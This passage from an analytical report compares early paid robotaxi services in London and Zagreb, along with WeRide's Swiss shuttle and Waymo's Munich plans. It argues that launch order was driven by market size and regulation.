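Wayve's passengers pay a normal fare, so London is a better test than Zagreb of whether people will accept the service as an ordinary ride. But that fare still has to cover a driver, so London is no more useful than Zagreb for judging whether robotaxis can make money.

The size of a service area can also be a misleading guide to availability. Wayve had one car for every 131 square kilometres at launch, while Verne had one for every nine. A London passenger could go almost anywhere in a Wayve car but was unlikely to have one nearby.

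Verne is ahead of the three developers in London on driverless operation, which matters most for the technology. It has carried invited passengers with an empty driving seat, and none of the three has done so there. WeRide's French shuttle is further ahead on driverless operation than the Zagreb service, but it covers a much smaller area because it serves one short route.

### Why did the largest cities come later?

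Paid robotaxi rides began in Zagreb, a city of fewer than 800,000 people, five months before they began in London, which has more than nine million. One explanation is that large cities are harder for robotaxis to drive in. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) described a medieval maze filled with cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians, and CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) mentioned the city's many roundabouts.

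This helps to explain why the drivers are still in the cars. The service could open in September because Wayve had tested in London since 2018 and, with a licensed driver at the wheel, did not have to wait until its software could handle every street alone.

British rules are a bigger reason, especially for Waymo. It could not have sold a driverless ride in London without a permit, however well its cars drove.

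But Zagreb was not much further along, since Verne could not sell driverless rides either. Ordinary paid rides in both cities relied on a person at the wheel, which existing British and Croatian law already allowed.

The other explanation is that the companies preferred a large market later to a small one now. Entering any city means building depots, hiring staff, surveying the streets or at least testing cars on them, and preparing a safety case. Waymo says it is investing tens of millions of pounds in its London operations. If entering a city cost £30 million, that would be £1 million a car for a fleet of 30 but £30,000 a car for a fleet of 1,000. A company with enough money to wait therefore has good reason to pick a city with enough riders for 1,000 cars.

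Munich fits this explanation well. Germany's law dates from 2021, but Waymo did not announce a German service until August 2026, when it was operating across much of the United States. The law can hardly explain the five-year delay. Waymo still had many American cities to expand into, where it already knew the rules and could often use the same depots and suppliers.

Chinese developers have had less choice, because of the American ban on their software and the permit freeze at home. A valley near Zurich offers WeRide few fares, but it gives the company a chance to build a European safety record with a public partner sharing the cost. Baidu's choice of villages in eastern Switzerland makes sense for the same reason. Pony.ai went to Zagreb because Verne was there, and Verne was there because Mate Rimac had promised his home city robotaxis in 2021. Since the service ended up in Zagreb largely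 by accident, it is weak evidence for a general rule about small cities.

On balance, the evidence therefore suggests that Waymo came to Europe late because of its choice of markets, and that it had no passengers in London by the end of 2026 because of British rules. Uber and Pony.ai may soon face the same choice of markets. Nordqvist reports that they want to put their 2,000 European robotaxis in five cities, an average of 400 each, while Verne plans 30 for Zagreb. Cities with enough demand for 400 robotaxis are also more likely to have a mayor who wants to limit their number.
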